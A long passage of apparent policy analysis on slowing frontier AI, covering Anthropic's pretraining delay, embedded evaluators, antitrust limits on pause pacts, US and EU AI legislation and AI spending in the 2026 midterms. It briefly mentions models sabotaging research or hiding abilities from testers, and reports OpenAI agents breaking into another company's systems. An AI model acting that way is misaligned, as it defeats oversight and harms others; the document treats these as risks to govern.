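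The replies came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Meta was the exception, as Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

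Agreeing with an essay is easy, so a better test is which of its steps anyone copied. OpenAI copied the first step, with Altman calling the evaluators a "great idea" and saying his company would follow suit. A White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. Nobody announced a shared limit on the rate of progress that September, although the four companies that had endorsed pacing supposedly all favoured one.

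On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, with several measures that Anthropic was taking alone:

- It had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would be at least six weeks, and longer if security and alignment were still not good enough.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.
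- It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic attached no condition about its rivals to any of these. In June it had offered to pause if everyone joined, but it ended up making a much smaller concession that didn't depend on other companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests the company had useful work to do with the time, though the count doesn't show how serious the issues were.

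Reports that day in The Straits Times, Axios and Fortune mention no rival that matched the delay or the waiting period, but they appeared within hours of the essay, too soon for a competitor to have rearranged a training schedule. By early December, then, the evaluators were the only measure that a rival had clearly adopted from Anthropic.

### How much time the delays buy

Even a six-week pause can use up a significant part of an AI company's lead. The essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the largest lead Anthropic is likely to have over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over Chinese developers.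 A company can't do that many times before it stops being the leader. The loss may be smaller, since a delay to pretraining need not postpone the finished model by six weeks if the staff use the time to prepare.

The 14-day wait is a weaker brake than its length suggests, because the previous model can carry on helping with research in the meantime. Suppose research would go *m* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days the company does work that the new model would have helped it finish in *w*/*m* days, so the wait sets it back by

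*w* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

| Waiting period | New model makes research 25% faster | New model doubles the speed | No research is possible without the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days lost | 7 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 90 days |

The last two rows show the range Amodei proposed for a general rule. At either length, the wait is the biggest sacrifice when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when a speed limit on self-improvement is most needed. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the shorter version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from far more dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days at most. Six of the longer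 waits would come to 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei said he wanted.

Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. A two-week delay could be valuable if testers use it to catch a model sabotaging research or hiding its abilities before anyone relies on its work. But for that purpose the delay should last as long as good tests take, and it's hard to see why that would be exactly 14 days for every model.

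### Investors and small leads

A Reuters report in The Straits Times treats the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. The gap could also reflect who would have to wait. Amodei proposed the longer wait for a law that would bind every frontier company, and the shorter one for Anthropic alone. A developer that would lose its lead only by waiting alone has good reason to offer a longer wait when everyone must wait. The difference between waiting alone and waiting together is larger when leads are small, as in the models of close races.

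The two leading companies took different approaches to going public. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November, less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That is a costly decision if safety was the main reason, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was, because companies also postpone listings for ordinary financial reasons.

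Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November after the company paused the release of its next AI model, which suggests that investors do not punish every act of restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, puts the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened, and The Straits Times had the shares up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading. That was 19% above the $83 at which the company first sold them, although the price had dipped below $83 the week before.

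One morning's rise in the share price is weak evidence of how investors view a delay. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have been buying because of them. They may also have thought the delay too short to hurt sales, or a sensible precaution against theft of the model. The rise counts against the claim that a listed company can't announce any delay without losing value, but it is very little guide to how shareholders would react to a year's delay that let a competitor take the lead.

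### Evaluators inside the company

ABC News describes embedded evaluators as teams with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic agreed to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

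The arrangement could make detection much faster. In the two-developer example, an agreement held if each side could discover cheating within 11 months, or within 3 months when the race was likely to end soon. An evaluator with access to a company's offices and computers might notice a forbidden training run within days. Evaluators can also observe things that satellite images and chip records can't show, such as whether researchers are using a new model during its 14-day wait. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which rivals and officials could hardly have measured from outside.

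This may not reassure a competitor. OpenAI would have to trust METR, or another evaluator, to notice a breach at Anthropic and report it publicly. A company that invited evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, perhaps when their findings matter most. Their departure would at least be a warning if somebody announced it. A legal requirement would make evaluators much harder to remove, and Amodei wants governments to impose one on the other frontier companies.

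Evaluators check a company against a standard that the company may have written itself. For example, Anthropic's 14-day rule doesn't apply if Anthropic decides that a model doesn't advance the frontier. Under a voluntary scheme, an evaluator could dispute that decision but not overrule it.

### Why a pact to pause may be illegal

US antitrust (competition) law makes it risky for companies to move from separate promises to a joint one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without asking whether there was a good reason for them.

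Agreements to limit output are the standard example of the second kind. If a few steelmakers agree to make less steel, the price goes up, and judges won't consider whether the steelmakers had good intentions. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a coordinated pause has the same form because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

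How much legal risk the companies run depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead sets out in five steps:

1. Developers or evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models.
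4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the parties defined beforehand.

The third step causes most of the trouble because it holds back one company's product when another company fails a test. The table compares three versions of the scheme against a legal mandate, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution.

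| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each developer | Intermediate | A court may still see a joint restraint |
| Formal agreement | All the developers, by a joint commitment | High, and possibly illegal per se | Lawyers may advise against signing |
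| Legal mandate | A legislature | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | The legislature has to act |

Only a formal agreement resembles a solution to the prisoner's dilemma, but every feature that would make it hold would also help a plaintiff. A written commitment proves that the companies agreed, notices show that they told one another when to stop, verification records show that they watched one another's output, and penalties for defection show that the restraint was binding. A vague understanding that nobody checks would be easier to defend in court, but it would do little to stop a developer from cheating.

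Embedded evaluators could end up with the same problem. An evaluator who tells the public whether Anthropic has kept its promises doesn't create an agreement between Anthropic and anyone else. But if the same organisation worked inside several companies, and its findings at one obliged the others to stop, it would become the mutual auditor.

The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts assume that Congress has decided in favour of competition, so a defendant can't easily argue that competition is too dangerous in its industry.

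AI companies can reply that the engineers' case concerned the ordinary quality of a service, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But even if a company might eventually win, its lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, class actions after the first suit, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow the federal government's lead.

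The two-developer example shows how much harm this uncertainty can do. In the stag hunt, with *q* at 0.25 and *p* at 0.35, a developer restrained itself if it thought there was at least a one in three chance that its rival would. Now suppose that joining the pact and keeping to it also carries an expected legal bill *B*. The required confidence becomes

*r* = (1.25 + *B*)/3.75.

If customers could show a loss of 1 and had a one in three chance of winning, triple damages would make *B* equal to 1 and raise the required confidence from 33% to 60%. A two in three chance would raise it to 87%. Once *B* exceeds 2.5, a developer prefers to race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. A legal risk well short of a ban can therefore keep developers from joining a pact that would otherwise have worked.

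Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the federal antitrust laws, to issue guidance on safety agreements. The agencies have already opened a joint inquiry into collaborations among competitors. Guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason would lower *B*, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

### The fight over an exemption

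In September, four consumers filed the lawsuit that Felstead had warned of in June. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Scripps News (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, identifies paying subscribers as the people the alleged pact might harm.

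The suit looks weak on Felstead's account of the law, because the plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and the four executives who praised the same essay on the same day may have done so independently. Still, the first press reports of a suit appeared only eight days after the essay. Executives now have a reason to consult a lawyer before responding publicly to a rival's next proposal.

Altman held that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He and Amodei were largely talking about different things. OpenAI can admit evaluators, monitor its models and delay their release without anyone's permission, whereas Amodei said companies would need government support for a mutual limit on the rate of progress. A statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is harder to reconcile with the law. He said that the company supported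 working with other frontier developers with or without government backing. Such work would be fairly safe legally if it meant sharing test methods, but not if it meant agreeing on when to slow down.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, opposed giving the companies anything in return for a slowdown, though he had left the government and could not grant or refuse a waiver. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier development voluntarily. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know the essay was a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules written to suit the companies they regulate. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than make them seek approval.

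Officials with a say were sceptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators were more receptive and tried to attach an exemption to annual defence legislation, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

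Ferguson's suspicion has an obvious basis, since a company could use safety rules to burden smaller competitors and an exemption to avoid competing with large ones. But a company that sincerely believed Amodei's argument would also ask for both, the rules because some developers won't volunteer and the exemption because those who do could be sued. The requests alone therefore don't show whether the companies are sincere. The terms they would accept are more informative. A company that wanted only safety should accept a narrow exemption that expires, covers no prices or customers, and lets officials read every message the parties exchange.

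### Self-interest, cartels and power

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) reject the exemption outright, call the request for it a ruse, and suggest another way to structure safety talks until Washington offers real leadership. The objection that companies are acting out of self-interest is strongest against a pact that would lock in the current leaders. If every developer had to grow at the same slow rate, the leaders would stay ahead and could spend less on research while charging customers as much as before.

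Anthropic's conduct in November partly answers this. The company gave up six weeks and moved staff away from building models without receiving an exemption, which is roughly what Sacks had dared it to do. Amodei also argues that safety legislation should leave existing liability in place, so that a company that obeys the rules can still be sued for carelessness. Someone who only wanted protection from the law would be unlikely to ask for that. But six weeks is a small sacrifice if it helps to win rules that last for years, and sceptics can reasonably wait for a larger one.

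A cartel and a safety pact differ in ways that a regulator could check. A cartel raises prices by restricting what customers can buy today. A safety pact could leave prices and released models alone, restrict only the training of models above a high capability level, and lift that restriction for any company that passes the tests. Newcomers far below that level could grow as fast as they liked. Subscribers would still wait longer for better models, since any form of pacing delays them. Felstead accepts that the industry's concentration is a concern. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, rather than a general exemption for AI companies.

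Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks the driver should stop the car. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the second essay.

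Amodei relies on a "race to the top," in which a leading company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This approach has a legal advantage that he doesn't dwell on, because each company acts alone and there is no agreement for anyone to challenge. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with a race to the top.

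The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but doubts the strategy. A company has to stay near the front for its example to count, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. The mechanism also seems best suited to practices that demand little of the company and attract recruits, such as giving evaluators badges. It is probably not suited to a 90-day wait, which would give up much of a typical lead over a competitor.

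Even a sincere and effective pact would leave a few executives in charge of the pace of AI development. Dave Karpf raises this problem in the title of his essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* If the heads of four companies can agree on when to slow down, they can also agree on when the danger has passed, and voters can't remove them if they are wrong. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate. But Anthropic chose the six weeks and the 14 days itself, and evaluators can confirm only that it kept to those numbers, not that they were the right ones. A legal mandate would give that choice to elected representatives and remove most of the antitrust risk. Felstead thinks it is the least likely of his remedies in the near term, because Congress would have to pass it.

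## National lawmaking: interest groups, voters and veto players

Legislatures often pass weak laws, or none, even when most voters want action. Two theories from political science help explain why. Mancur Olson's is about which groups organise, and George Tsebelis's is about how many actors can block a change in the law.

### Who organises and who can refuse

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a safety law would cost each of five developers $200 million and would be worth $50 to each of 100 million households. The households would gain $5 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion. But if a $10 million campaign cut the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, it would save each developer $20 million on average, so a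 single developer would pay for the campaign even if the other four gave nothing. A household that gave its whole $50 to support the law would barely change the odds, and it would benefit without giving anything if other people's contributions got the law passed.

Large groups sometimes organise, but Olson thought they needed either a benefit that only members get or an organisation that already exists for another purpose, such as a trade union.

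A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that change gets harder as these players become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. Suppose AI rules are placed on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a licence for every model), and each veto player prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. If current policy is at *s*, a player whose ideal *i* is stricter will accept anything between *s* and 2*i* − *s*. With current policy at 1, a legislature with an ideal of 8 would accept any stricter law on the scale, while a governor with an ideal of 3.5 would accept nothing above 6.

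Adding a senate with an ideal of 5 does not change the limit of 6, because the senate would accept everything the governor would. Adding a president with an ideal of 1.5 lowers the limit to 2, and a president with an ideal of 0.5 would block any tightening. The least willing veto player sets the limit, so simply counting veto players can mislead.

### What California gave up to get a law

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate frontier AI, by large majorities in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener in September 2025. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

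| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and a way to shut the model down | A published framework, which the developer must follow |
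| Release | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that did serious harm | $1 million per violation |

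For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed the later bill, SB 53, outright. Trade associations still objected to SB 53, but the big developers opposed it much less strongly than SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

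In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 largely follows their recommendations on transparency.

Both theories fit this record. If SB 1047 stood at 8 on the scale, SB 53 at 4 and the old law at 1, Newsom's decisions imply that his ideal was between 2.5 and 4.5, but they don't show whether lobbying put it there. Olson's theory explains the details better, since the audit, the ban on risky releases and the large fines were dropped, and these would have cost developers the most. Yet many of the companies had wanted no state law at all in 2024, and they did not get that.

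New York followed a similar path within a single bill. The RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still went a little further than California, because it kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial regulator.

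Illinois became the third state with such a law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in all three states concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state, so three formal veto players came from one party. Tsebelis would expect new laws to appear first under roughly these conditions.

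The three laws leave many decisions to officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The fight over overriding the states

Companies dislike following different rules in each state, and many want Congress to replace those rules with one national law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

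Olson's theory seems to predict the opposite result, because a few companies stood to gain a great deal from the moratorium while the public's loss was spread thinly. But the groups that opposed it were already organised. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, all of whom would have lost some power. Musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices, and Marsha Blackburn, one of the state's senators, led the effort to strike the moratorium.

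The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition to it, because Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote is good evidence that overriding state AI laws without replacing them was unpopular, but it doesn't mean that 99 senators would reject an override that came with strong federal rules.

Supporters of federal limits on state AI laws kept pursuing them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In Congress, the proposals became narrower.

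| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override limited to three specific functions |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override, together with new federal powers |
| Three bills, December 2026 | No override of stronger state laws |

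Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft, which left states free to regulate how people use AI models. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour, but calls the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

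Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the June draft, then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more sponsors from each party (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. According to Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed this version. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

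Senate negotiators tried a bigger trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models, while overriding state AI laws. In principle, such a deal gives each side what it cares about most. Two days later, a coalition that included Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen rejected the override of state laws. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked senators for mandatory standards and independent audits, and told them not to swap strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

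### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that, as of early December, would have given the federal government real power over frontier models. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model.

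| Bill | Who would test models | Other rules on release | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, draft text of 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act, introduced 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
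| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan, without Obernolte |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the speed limit that Amodei wants. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

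Hashim and colleagues see the absence of any override as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Sponsors are certainly willing to propose different bills, but it is less clear whether legislators' votes have shifted too, because the original FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and the revised one had lost its Republican co-author. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Tsebelis's theory would predict this, because a bill that moves towards one veto player tends to move away from another.

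None of the three had much prospect of passing in 2026. The sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, so committees should be friendlier to their bills. But most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto by the Republican president takes two-thirds of each chamber. The change of control will also leave the veto players more divided by party than they were in December.

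Party may be a poor measure here, though. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The president could therefore be closer to these bills than most Republicans in Congress, or he might see no need for a law that limits his own discretion. Executive action needs only the president's consent, so it can start quickly, but the next president can end it just as quickly.

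Smaller measures advance more easily. In June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. An office that develops standards places almost no burden on anyone until someone makes them binding.

### Europe's law and its postponement

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024, although it has more veto players than any American state. The European Commission proposes laws, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have to approve them. Council approval requires the votes of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population between them can block a law.

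That rule nearly came into play in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to form a blocking minority. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

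These duties began in August 2025. The EU therefore has binding rules for frontier models, with a compute threshold one-tenth of California's. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed a different part of the law: the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works inside medical devices. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for another, delays of 16 and 12 months (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

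This quick change is consistent with Tsebelis's argument that a system with many veto players should be slow to amend its laws, because doing nothing would not have preserved the existing situation. The duties would have started on 2 August, six days after the amendment took effect. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, so even a government that wanted strict rules could prefer a delay to a confused start. On the scale used earlier, all the veto players were on the same side of this default outcome, so they could agree to move away from it.

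The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Without this concession, some members of the Parliament might have found the delay harder to support.

Olson's theory explains part of the outcome. In 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, while the job applicants and patients whom the rules would protect had no comparable campaign. But the theory also predicts relief for the few companies that build frontier models, and their duties stayed in place. Most of those companies are American, so they probably have less influence on European governments than domestic manufacturers do. The amendment mainly helps companies that use AI in sensitive products, so it is weak evidence that Europe has become more lenient toward frontier AI.

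### Money in the 2026 midterms

American companies can lobby legislators and also try to influence who gets elected. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Influencing elections costs far more, and companies do it mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

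Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its biggest donors. The network also aims to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

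The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Two investors supplied half of a $100 million fund, as Olson's theory would predict. Public First also fits the theory, though less obviously, because its money came largely from people at an AI company and much less from the public that stands to benefit from safety rules. The contest over AI law was therefore partly between two groups of companies, and the public's side had money because one developer's preferences overlapped with the public's. If Anthropic changed its mind, that side would again depend on households contributing $50 each, as in the opening example.

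Sledge's analysis of federal records finds that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York City. Stan's figures for that race total about $23 million, with $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. The $8.1 million is more than four times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

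Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters minded the RAISE Act. It may still have frightened other legislators, who could reasonably conclude that writing an AI law would lead to millions of dollars of advertisements against them.

By the autumn the networks had become cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham with either $4.1 million or $4.8 million, as counts differ. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

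Some headline figures make the AI industry's defeat look larger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, after spending $74.7 million on the losing side. Most of that was crypto money, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race. The AI sums White lists for the nine defeats add up to about $7 million, some of it from Public First. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) adds that the committees also backed candidates who were certain to win, which lets them advertise a high success rate.

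Both AI networks backed candidates who lost, mostly Republicans in a good year for Democrats. But Public First also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost his seat. AI committees spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

He may be right about votes, but money can also deter legislators from introducing a bill at all, and election results would not show that. White makes a similar point about crypto, whose influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of the industry's committees. Two of December's three bills appeared within a month of the midterms and were stronger than the summer's bills, which is consistent with legislators being less afraid. The summer's security incidents are at least as good an explanation. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors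 was already asking in August for new rules on containing AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Why popular rules may win few votes

Large majorities of Americans want the government to regulate AI, and the newsletter *Transformer* reported in December that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. But polls count every answer equally, however little the person cares about the issue, and an opinion matters in an election only if it changes someone's vote.

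A small change in how strongly voters feel about AI regulation can matter more than a large change in how many support it. Suppose 70% of 100,000 voters favour regulation and 30% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a politician who backs regulation gains 1,400 votes and loses 1,800, a net loss of 400 despite majority support. If 3% of the supporters would switch, she gains 2,100 votes and comes out 300 ahead.

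The midterms give only rough evidence of how strongly voters feel. Chow concludes that anger over data centres helped Democrats win key races. Andrews's nickname for her opponent suggests that at least one successful candidate thought the subject would win votes. But Democrats did well in many places for many reasons, and we can't tell from her result in South Carolina how she would have done without the issue. A better test would compare similar districts with and without a local fight over AI.

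### When costs are local

Ballot measures come closer to isolating the issue, because people vote on it directly. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states faced 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists higher utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

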